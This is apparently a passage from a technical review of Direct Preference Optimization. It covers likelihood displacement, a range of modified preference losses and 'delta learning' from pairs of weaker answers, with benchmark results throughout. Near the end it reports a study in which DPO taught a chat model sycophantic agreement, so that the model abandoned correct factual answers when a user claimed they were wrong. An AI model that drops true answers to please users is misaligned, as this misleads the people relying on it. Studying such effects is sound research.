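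Razin and colleagues object that DPO also pushes the preferred response up. In the one-token case with a fixed hidden state, this push and the downward push on the rejected response cancel exactly for every other token, so the preferred token's probability in the first example rises from 0.20 to 0.41. Squeezing therefore can't be the whole explanation. But their proof covers only one-token responses. In longer responses, the two pushes act after different opening words and may not cancel, so squeezing may still contribute.

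Later papers have taken up both accounts. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon and traces it to directions of high curvature, where the gradient changes quickly. As a remedy, it proposes an existing training method that favours weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies squeezing in models that process images and text. It finds squeezing when the model already gives the rejected answer a low probability, and attributes it to the poorly controlled gradient from that answer rather than to preference training as such.

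*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes another argument, that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. In this argument, the average log-ratio of those responses, log(π/π_ref), equals minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. This would be true if the preferred responses were a representative sample of the reference model's output. For example, if the reference model splits evenly between two answers and training changes the split to 90% and 10%, the average log-ratio over the reference model's answers is −0.51, even though one answer has become more likely. But raters select the preferred responses, so they may not be representative. In the runs on human-labelled pairs, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose.

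### How strongly DPO pushes down the rejected response

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe a sequence of three problems: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training then does little except suppress it further, and probability spreads to responses outside the data. Their explanation starts with the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability. The gradient for the rejected response is larger than the one for the preferred response by a factor of

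π(y_w) / π(y_l).

At probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03, the factor is 10, and it grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a related point about the logarithm in the loss. If both responses start at a probability of 0.10, raising the preferred response's probability can add at most 2.3 to the margin, while cutting the rejected response's probability to 0.001 adds 4.6.

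The gradient argument is weaker than it looks, because training changes a network's probabilities only through its scores. When a response is rare, a small change in its score barely changes its probability, which offsets the large gradient. The gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are always equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients are balanced, but they compare gradients on rewards with gradients on probabilities. A more convincing difference is that rewards, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to one.

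Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mild when the preferred and rejected responses both started with a fairly high probability (0.12 each), and worse when one or both started at 0.02.

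They then trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems, with GPT-4 grading the solutions. Before DPO, 32.2% of the 13-billion-parameter model's solutions got top marks. This rose to 37.1% when both responses in each pair came from the model itself, and fell to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. The source of the pairs mattered much less for the 33-billion-parameter model, whose share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own responses and to 46.6% with responses from elsewhere.

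This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment, where both responses also came from the model being trained. The results probably differ because the teams chose pairs differently. Yan and colleagues generated eight solutions per problem, paired the best with the worst, and dropped problems whose solutions were all good or all bad. Razin and colleagues generated only two responses per prompt and kept every pair, including the many with two refusals.

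Together, the experiments suggest using pairs of responses that the model could plausibly produce but that differ clearly in the quality that matters. For ordinary training, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that a better preferred response usually helps more than a carefully chosen rejected one.

### Where displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful. Developers have used DPO to improve general instruction following, where a prompt has many acceptable answers and the lost probability can easily go to another good one. In mathematics, only a few answers are correct, so the lost probability is more likely to go to a wrong one. Several earlier teams had found that DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning tests, and Razin and colleagues regard this as another case of catastrophic displacement.

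The refusal result comes from two models released in 2024, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. The training data contained only unsafe prompts, whereas developers normally mix safety data with ordinary requests. Even for these models, the theory describes only how probabilities change at a given moment in training. For responses longer than one token, it doesn't yet predict in general which kinds of response will become more likely, so developers have to sample from the trained model to find out whether the displacement was benign.

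## Changes to the preference loss that protect the preferred response

With u for the preferred response's log-ratio, log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)), and v for the rejected response's, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( τ × (u − v) ).

Like IPO and reward distillation, it constrains only the gap u − v. Many proposals add something that depends on u or v separately. Some change which model has the lowest loss, while others change only the path training takes.

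### Rewarding the preferred response directly

The simplest change adds a likelihood term:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(y_w).

Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response stopped the fall in refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. CPO, another preference loss, combines such a term with a DPO-style comparison that has no reference model. The comparison has less effect once the model separates a pair well, but the likelihood term keeps training the model to imitate the preferred response. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* that CPO could make both the preferred and rejected responses more likely, because the probabilities of two similar responses tend to rise together.

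DPOP penalizes the margin only when the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as subtracting max(0, −u) from the margin. If u is −3, the penalty reduces the margin by 3. Training can still offset this by lowering v by another 3, so the penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, apply the likelihood term to only a small part of the data. Their method, MixDPO, uses the quality ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. It first trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ clearly, starting with the largest differences. For the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, it then trains only on the likelihood of the preferred responses.

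### A smaller weight on the rejected response

DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( τ × (u − f × v) ).

Cutting the probabilities of both responses to a tenth lowers u and v by 2.3 each. DPO's loss stays the same because it depends only on u − v. The modified loss uses u − f × v instead, which falls by 0.23 at f = 0.9, so the loss rises.

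Yang and colleagues compared one training step under DPO-Shift with one under DPO and proved that protecting the preferred response slows the growth of the margin when the two responses are similar. If a change in the weights that makes the rejected response less likely does the same to the preferred one, pushing less on the rejected response keeps the preferred one more likely. But it also keeps the rejected response more likely, usually by a larger amount, which is why the margin grows less. Both effects are proportional to 1 − f. On UltraFeedback, DPO-Shift helped the preferred response in 71.4% of pairs and hurt the margin in 81.7%. Some pairs in this dataset are very similar, including one in which both responses are "Female."

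The benchmark results reflect the trade-off. On MT-Bench, which scores a chatbot's answers out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with f = 0.5 and 6.74 with f = 0.9. For Qwen2-7B, none of the ten fixed weights beat DPO's 6.88, though a weight that rose from 0.95 to 1 during training reached 7.04. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. At a fixed weight of 0.95, perplexity on the preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, but neither model beat DPO on MT-Bench at that weight. A weight above 1 was much worse. At 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

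Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, let the weight vary with the margin. Their method is for models that process images and text, where the two responses often name the same objects. With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards τ × u and τ × v, the weight is

α = (r_w − target) / r_l, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where the target is 0.1 times the total number of tokens in the two responses. Suppose the target is 10. At rewards of 4 and −4, the formula gives 1.5, so the limit of 1 applies and the loss is the same as DPO's. At 4 and −20, the weight falls to 0.3, which reduces the pressure on a rejected response that is already rare. In the experiments, the weight stayed between 0.3 and 0.95.

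DPO ended with implicit rewards of about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones, while ACPO ended with about +10 and −20. The preferred reward under DPO had fallen from an earlier peak but was still above zero, the reference model's level. At the paper's τ of 0.1, a reward of +2 means the preferred response is e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as likely as it was before training. In the refusal experiment, by contrast, the preferred responses ended up less likely than before training.

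On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 with DPO, 89.0 with DPO-Shift and 89.2 with ACPO. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.9 with both DPO and DPO-Shift, and 89.3 with ACPO. Fixing the weight at 1 removed ACPO's gain on POPE but left its score on MMBench, a broader test, unchanged at 0.830. Huang and colleagues used 320,000 private preference pairs, so other teams can't repeat the experiment exactly.

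### Limits on the pair's total probability

Asadi and colleagues treat DPO as a classifier that has to assign a given probability to the preferred response winning. If that target is below 1, the loss is lowest whenever

π(y_w) = η × π(y_l),

where η depends on the target, τ and the reference model. With a target of 10/11, τ = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, η is 20. The probabilities 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. On a graph of one probability against the other, the solutions form a straight line through the point where both are zero.

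One equation can't determine two probabilities, so Asadi and colleagues add a second. Their method, C-3DPO (later renamed C2-DPO), can keep either the sum or the product of the two probabilities at its reference value. In the example, keeping the sum gives about 0.029 and 0.0014, and keeping the product gives about 0.063 and 0.0032. Both options raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. Keeping the sum also limits the preferred response's gain to the probability that the rejected response started with.

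In practice, they add the constraint as a penalty. For the product, the loss becomes

loss = DPO loss + λ × (u + v)².

If both responses become much less likely, the log-ratios u and v are both large and negative, so the penalty is large. The penalty is zero if one log-ratio rises by as much as the other falls. The product version did better than the sum version against DPO. On MT-Bench, it also scored higher than DPO, DPOP and Cal-DPO, which pulls the two implicit rewards towards fixed targets of +½ and −½. On a summarisation task, it improved on DPO only when the models sampled more randomly.

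### Restoring the full regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to a part of the DPO loss that doesn't depend on the labels. Let d be the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Since log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d, the loss for one pair splits into

−log σ(d) = −d/2 + R(d), where R(d) = −½ × [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ].

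The term −d/2 raises the implicit reward of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. R(d) is a regulariser that pulls the two rewards together. It is lowest at d = 0 and has the same value whichever response won, so it could be computed for any two responses, including ones no rater has seen. DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs. If it covered all responses, lowering the rewards of both members of a pair would widen their gap from the other responses and so increase R.

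Because a sum over all possible responses is impossible to compute, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) combines all the unlabelled responses into one item, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. For preference pairs, this is equivalent to adding comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the combined item. Guo and colleagues proved that the loss has an optimum if the regulariser is strong enough. At that optimum, relative to the reference model, a preferred response's probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the combined item's, and a rejected response's by a smaller one. With a single pair, the preferred response must therefore become more likely than under the reference model, because the probabilities sum to 1 and cannot all fall.

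A language model gives any two long responses tiny probabilities, so the combined item has nearly all the probability before and after training. The ties therefore mostly pull each labelled response's implicit reward towards zero. But PRO doesn't control which unlabelled responses gain probability, and this determined whether displacement was harmful in the refusal experiment. Guo and colleagues consider this a much smaller problem, since most unlabelled responses start out extremely unlikely and their total probability can't keep growing.

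As Pythia-6.9B trained with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, its responses became much longer and won fewer comparisons. With PRO, response length and win rate stayed roughly constant.

### Judging each response by itself

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't compare responses. It needs only a label that says whether a response is desirable, so engineers can split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable response. In the simplified form that corresponds to the gradients listed by Chen and colleagues, the loss for two such responses is

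loss = −λ_w × σ(u) + λ_l × σ(v).

(The full method also measures u and v relative to a running estimate of the KL divergence.) Lowering u now raises the loss, whatever happens to v. But the slope of σ is 0.25 at u = 0 and only 0.03 at u = −3.4, where the preferred response has become 30 times rarer. The gradient that raises its probability is then about an eighth as strong as it was at u = 0, so KTO is poor at restoring responses that have already lost most of their probability.

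Judging responses separately also didn't stop them from growing longer. In the Pythia experiment, Guo and colleagues found that the average length under KTO rose from 113.6 to 235.6 while the win rate fell by 6.64%.

KTO and a version of PRO can both use data in which desirable responses far outnumber undesirable ones, or the reverse. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desirable responses, the win rate was 22.56% with KTO and 5.57% with PRO, and both models produced a lot of repetitive, meaningless text. A much stronger regulariser raised PRO's win rate to 57.21%, above the 53.37% PRO had reached on the full data.

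### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which DPO is derived. They write it as

penalty = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y) × f( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The function f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence. Other choices lead to the loss

loss = −log σ( τ × [ f′(t_w) − f′(t_l) ] ),

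where t_w and t_l are the two responses' probabilities divided by their reference values, and f′ is the slope of f.

Pipano and colleagues proved that minimizing this loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. In that problem, the penalty on a response is lowest where f has its minimum. For f(t) = t ln t, the slope is ln t + 1, which is zero at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Reducing a response to 37% of its reference probability therefore lowers its penalty from 0 to −0.37 times that reference probability. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution reduces the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, including the preferred ones, to at most 37% of their reference values.

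To avoid displacement, f must reach its minimum at t = 1 or above. The usual KL choice does not meet this condition. Pipano and colleagues proved only that the condition is necessary, so a function that meets it may still allow displacement.

Their own choice, f(t) = (ln t)²/2, has its minimum at exactly 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides each log-ratio by the ratio itself:

loss = −log σ( τ × [ u/t_w − v/t_l ] ).

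SquaredPO divides the rejected response's term by t_l, the response's probability relative to the reference model. The term therefore grows quickly as the response becomes rarer, and a small fall in its log-probability is enough to reduce the loss. At τ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, DPO has to lower the rejected response's log-probability by 230 to bring the loss down to 0.095 without changing the preferred response, while SquaredPO has to lower it by only about 4. A smaller fall is less likely to lower the preferred response's probability too. The formula also limits the gain from raising the preferred response, because its term, u/t_w, peaks when the response is e (about 2.7) times as likely as under the reference model.

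Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using either DPO or SquaredPO. Preferred responses lost probability under both methods, but less under SquaredPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four epochs, DPO's summaries beat the original model's 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for SquaredPO's. SquaredPO thus prevented damage from long training but barely improved on the original model's summaries. After a single epoch, DPO matched or slightly beat SquaredPO on the summaries and on two general benchmarks.

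### Rebalancing the two gradients

Chen, Wu and colleagues leave the value of the loss alone and change only the gradients. A preference loss moves the network's weights along two directions, one that raises the preferred response and one that lowers the rejected response. Let g_w and g_l be the lengths of the two responses' log-probability gradients, ρ the cosine of the angle between them, and d_w and d_l the weights that the loss gives them. Then the preferred response's log-probability changes at the rate

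d_w × g_w² − d_l × ρ × g_w × g_l.

DPO always gives the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities the same weight. Suppose these gradients have norms g_w = 1 and g_l = 2 and cosine similarity ρ = 0.8. With both weights at 1, the preferred log-probability changes at a rate of −0.6 and the rejected one at −2.4, so the margin grows even though both responses lose probability.

The preferred response's probability holds steady or rises, and the rejected one's holds steady or falls, if d_w/d_l lies between ρ × g_l/g_w and g_l/(ρ × g_w). In the example, this range is 1.6 to 2.5. Reward calibration rescales the gradients so that the ratio equals g_l/g_w, which is 2 here. The rates become +0.28 for the preferred response and −0.57 for the rejected one, so the preferred response gains, but the margin grows about half as fast as it does without calibration. The range is very narrow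 if the two gradients point in almost the same direction.

Calibration helped most in runs that had gone badly wrong without it. With Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. The uncalibrated model had scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of science questions mostly with four options, about what guessing would give. SimPO, a loss that uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference model, already scored well, and calibration raised its average only from 36.36 to 36.37. DPO on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 44.8 to 45.3.

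ComPO also uses comparisons to guide training, but it doesn't compute a gradient for the pairs it handles. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, first train with DPO on pairs whose responses differ clearly in log-probability under the reference model. They use ComPO for the remaining pairs, trying at least 1,600 small random changes to the output layer and checking whether each one makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely on average. They combine the results into one update to the layer only if more than 20% of the changes pass.

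With Mistral-7B-Instruct, ComPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of chatbot prompts, from DPO's 24.1% to 26.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it lowered the win rate from DPO's 14.4% to 10.5%, slightly below the 10.9% before any preference training. Discarding the less distinct pairs without using ComPO didn't reliably beat DPO.

### Which proposals change the optimum

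The table compares these losses on the three-response example from the discussion of one-sided preferences. It uses τ = 1 and assumes that each response has its own parameter. Models A and B have the same DPO loss, but the preferred response has a probability of 0.60 under model A and only 0.01 under model B.

| Loss | Model A | Model B | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.095 | 0.095 | Rejected response vanishes, preferred can have any probability above zero |
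| Likelihood term, λ = 1 | 0.61 | 4.70 | Preferred response approaches certainty |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.16 | Same as DPO |
| C2-DPO, product version, λ = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.92 | Preferred and rejected both keep some probability |
| PRO, equal weight on each comparison | 1.81 | 5.57 | All three keep some probability |
| KTO, simplified, plus a constant of 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | Preferred response approaches certainty |
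| SquaredPO | 0.0002 | practically 0 | Same as DPO |
| Reward calibration | 0.095 | 0.095 | Same as DPO |

The likelihood term, C2-DPO, PRO and KTO change the optimum. DPO-Shift favours model A at any given stage, but its loss can still get arbitrarily close to zero as the rejected response's probability vanishes, even if the preferred response is extremely improbable. SquaredPO has a slightly lower loss for model B than for model A, which shows why its condition on f isn't sufficient. It protects the preferred response because training slows down after a smaller fall in the rejected response's probability. ACPO has no entry because the optimiser treats its changing weight as a constant, so training doesn't follow the gradient of one fixed loss.

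A unique or finite optimum isn't necessarily good. For example, a likelihood term rewards copying the preferred response word for word, even when many other answers would be just as good.

### Head-to-head results

Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with a range of preference losses, mostly using models that another team had trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives win rates in per cent for AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, and scores out of 10 for MT-Bench.

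| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 | 3.9 | 4.82 | 2.39 | 3.0 | 4.53 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 20.4 | 5.94 | 5.14 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| CPO | 4.25 | 12.8 | 5.64 | 4.04 | 4.6 | 4.60 |
| IPO | 5.89 | 20.6 | 6.01 | 5.45 | 6.8 | 4.73 |
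| KTO | 4.27 | 17.6 | 6.03 | 5.02 | 5.0 | 4.56 |
| SimPO | 6.77 | 20.2 | 6.09 | 4.30 | 11.2 | 5.34 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 16.6 | 6.17 | 7.67 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

CPO, which rewards the likelihood of every preferred response, did worse than DPO in all six columns. MixDPO, which rewards it only for the closest pairs, had the best results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but scored below DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama. It was also sensitive to the cut-off. When about half of the pairs were trained with the likelihood loss, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 14.42% to 3.80%, close to its level before preference training. Pang and colleagues believe that the likelihood stage also discourages overly long answers, so MixDPO's advantage may not come entirely from protecting the preferred responses.

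KTO looks better in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, who tried several penalty strengths for every method and reported the best results. Starting from another version of Mistral-7B, KTO scored 17.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.98 on MT-Bench, against 18.4% and 5.52 for DPO. PRO trained on pairs scored 20.2% and 6.06. It also scored 29.0% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, against DPO's 19.2%, but was slightly below DPO on ARC (61.3% against 61.8%).

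Asadi and colleagues noticed that making the preferred response more likely doesn't always produce the best model. They usually got the best results when some responses outside the dataset gained probability. This makes sense if the model can already write a better answer than the preferred one. Anchored Preference Optimization has a separate loss for pairs whose preferred response is worse than the model's own answers.

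## Preference pairs weaker than the model being trained

Most changes to the DPO loss assume that the preferred response should become more likely. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues question that assumption in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). Suppose a dataset's preferred answers deserve 8 out of 10, its rejected answers deserve 6, and the model already writes answers that deserve 9. The labels are correct, but training the model to write the preferred answers makes it worse.

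Preference pairs weaker than the model being trained may be common. About 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's comparisons of chatbots. The share of winning answers that are worse than what Llama would write may be below 80%, because answers that won their comparisons are probably better than their models' usual work.

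### Two losses for two situations

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) lets engineers choose whether the preferred response should gain or lose probability. With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, its two main versions are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l),

APO-down loss = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l).

APO-zero is meant for preferred responses that are better than the model's own answers, and APO-down for those that are worse. APO-zero has the same form as the simplified KTO loss.

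The gradients depend on the slope of σ, which is δ(z) = σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)). This is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.20 at 1 or −1. If each reward could move independently, gradient descent would change them at these rates:

| Loss | Preferred reward | Rejected reward |
|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | +δ(r_w) | −δ(r_l) |
| APO-down | δ(r_w − r_l) − δ(r_w) | −δ(r_w − r_l) |

Both rewards start at zero. APO-zero immediately raises the preferred reward and lowers the rejected one, each at a rate of 0.25. APO-down at first only lowers the rejected reward. Once the rejected reward reaches −1, the preferred reward falls at about 0.05 and the rejected one at about 0.20.

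The two losses rank models A and B from the three-response example differently. Both models have the same DPO loss, although model B almost always gives the third response, which no rater has seen. APO-zero is lower for model A (−0.50 against −0.03), and APO-down is lower for model B (−0.88 against −0.24). Model B is the better choice only if the third response is better than the preferred one. APO-down has no term that depends on whether it is, and the loss keeps falling as the probabilities of both labelled responses approach zero.

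### Minimally edited pairs

A pair can also mislead the model if its two answers differ in ways unrelated to quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore created pairs by revision, a method they call CLAIR. The model being trained writes an answer, which becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then improves it while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the preferred response. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three and kept most of the rest.

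They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset for 18 epochs. The table gives the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over the 18 saved models. Llama scored 41.45% before this training.

| Source of the preferred answer | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
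| Other models, mostly weaker than Llama | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Llama, better of two answers | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, revising Llama's answer (CLAIR) | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, writing a new answer | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

The first and third rows support the argument for two losses. Lowering the probability of the preferred responses helped when they mostly came from weaker models and hurt when they were improvements on Llama's own answers. A later version of the test gave the same order for these two datasets. The second row is less clear, because APO-zero produced the best single model but APO-down had the better average.

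The best model, trained on CLAIR pairs with APO-zero, gained 7.65 points. This gain is somewhat inflated because the team chose the best of 18 saved models by their scores on the same test.

In the last row, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred answer and Llama every rejected one, yet all three losses lowered the average score. Only plain imitation of GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised it, by 0.49 points. The two answers in each pair shared less text than those in CLAIR pairs, so training could widen the margin through many irrelevant differences.

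### Gains from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that comparisons can teach a model something its examples can't. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if it already writes better answers than both.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, after removing every answer by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Before training, it averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered the average to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

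A toy experiment isolated the effect by counting the bold section headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 of them.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers have 3 headings | 6.1 |

DPO trained a model to write more headings using pairs of answers that all had fewer headings than the model usually wrote. But the trained model turned almost every word into a heading, so the pairs increased its use of headings without limiting it.

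The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model already trained to follow instructions. Its developers' preference data required answers from models with around 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judging. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge, taking every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

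| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Score of the model that wrote the rejected answers | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | | 63.0 |

The best pair included Qwen 3B, which had a slightly higher average than Tülu and scored 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with Tülu's 31.2%, so that pair wasn't strictly weaker. The 1.5B pair gives cleaner evidence on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its two Qwen models scored 66.2% and 39.2%, but training on the pair raised Tülu's score from 76.0% to 79.8%. By contrast, imitating Qwen's answers helped Tülu only when they came from a Qwen model stronger than Tülu.

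Reversing the labels tests whether any preference training would have helped. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model in the same family, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. These differences are small but in the predicted directions.

Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The gains grew with the quality gap between the two answers, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Two pairings made Tülu worse, those in which the 72B model's answers were preferred to the 32B model's and to the 14B model's. In both cases, training made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this suppressed answers much better than Tülu's own.

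### How two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that is defined by a direction in space. If the data vary equally in all directions, the classifier's accuracy depends only on its angle from the correct direction: 0° gives 100% and 90° gives 50%. The student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a worse one. With θ_better and θ_worse for the teachers' directions, both scaled to length 1, the average training step is proportional to

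θ_better − θ_worse.

The better teacher is closer to the correct direction, so this difference always has a positive component in that direction. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, these errors are usually almost perpendicular to the student's, so a short period of training helps more than it harms.

Suppose a student has 80% accuracy, its two teachers have 70% and 60%, and the errors of all three are perpendicular to each other. The teachers' components along the correct direction are 0.588 and 0.309, a difference of 0.279. At the best stopping point, the student reaches only 80.2%. If training continues about 13 times as far as that, accuracy falls to 71%.

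The gain can be much larger if the teachers make similar errors, because these errors mostly cancel in the difference. If both teachers err in the same direction, and that direction is still perpendicular to the student's error, the best stopping point gives 87%. This may be one reason to pair models from the same family. But language models are far more complicated than this classifier, and the theorem doesn't explain why their gains level off.

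### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to train its open Olmo 3 models. For the reasoning model, the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a control experiment on a 7B development model whose average score was 70.3. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In a separate comparison, the model reached 74.1 when reinforcement learning followed DPO and 71.9 with reinforcement learning but without DPO, though each result comes from a single run.

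Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same tests, so the preferred answers didn't come from a weaker model. The developers conjecture that these answers were still worse than the ones Olmo had already trained on. The control therefore supports the claim that Olmo learned from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, but not the stronger claim that pairs from two weaker models are enough.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same pattern with weaker teachers. Training an 8B reasoning model to imitate a 7B model's solutions to maths problems made it worse, while training it to prefer those solutions to a 3B model's made it better. A result that is harder to explain is that training on pairs of solutions from a single 4B model raised accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right.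 They infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Since they didn't control for that quality in this test, some of the gain may come from preference training in general.

A fixed pair of models also differs in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature, such as bold text, predicts which answer is preferred:

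accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_w − p_l|,

where p_w and p_l are the shares of each model's answers that have the feature. If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, looking for bold text gives 75% accuracy. More data doesn't reduce this. For one pair of models, a classifier that used only formatting separated their answers to GSM8K problems perfectly.

Curci and colleagues found that judged answers from many models raised a 1B Olmo 2 model's average score by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Geng and colleagues had found that data from a single pair matched the judged data for a 7B Olmo 2 model. The two teams used different teachers and students, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than single pairs for three of the four students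 that Curci and colleagues tested, but much worse results than the judged data.

Some of the unwanted differences are not visible in the answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions that they could answer correctly, then told them they were wrong. The 7B Olmo 3 chat model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training only on the pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. The larger Qwen model abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and Olmo learned this difference from data with no clear examples of the behaviour. APO-zero and APO-down transferred it at least as strongly as DPO, so controlling whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls doesn't control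 which differences the model learns.

### When a falling probability is the right outcome

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single step of DPO makes a response more likely only if its true chance of beating its opponents in the data is higher than the chance implied by the model's current rewards. The implied chance starts at 50% for every response, so a response that truly wins 70% of the time becomes more likely at first. Against a single opponent, it stops rising when its reward is 0.85 higher than the opponent's, and would fall if the gap were larger.

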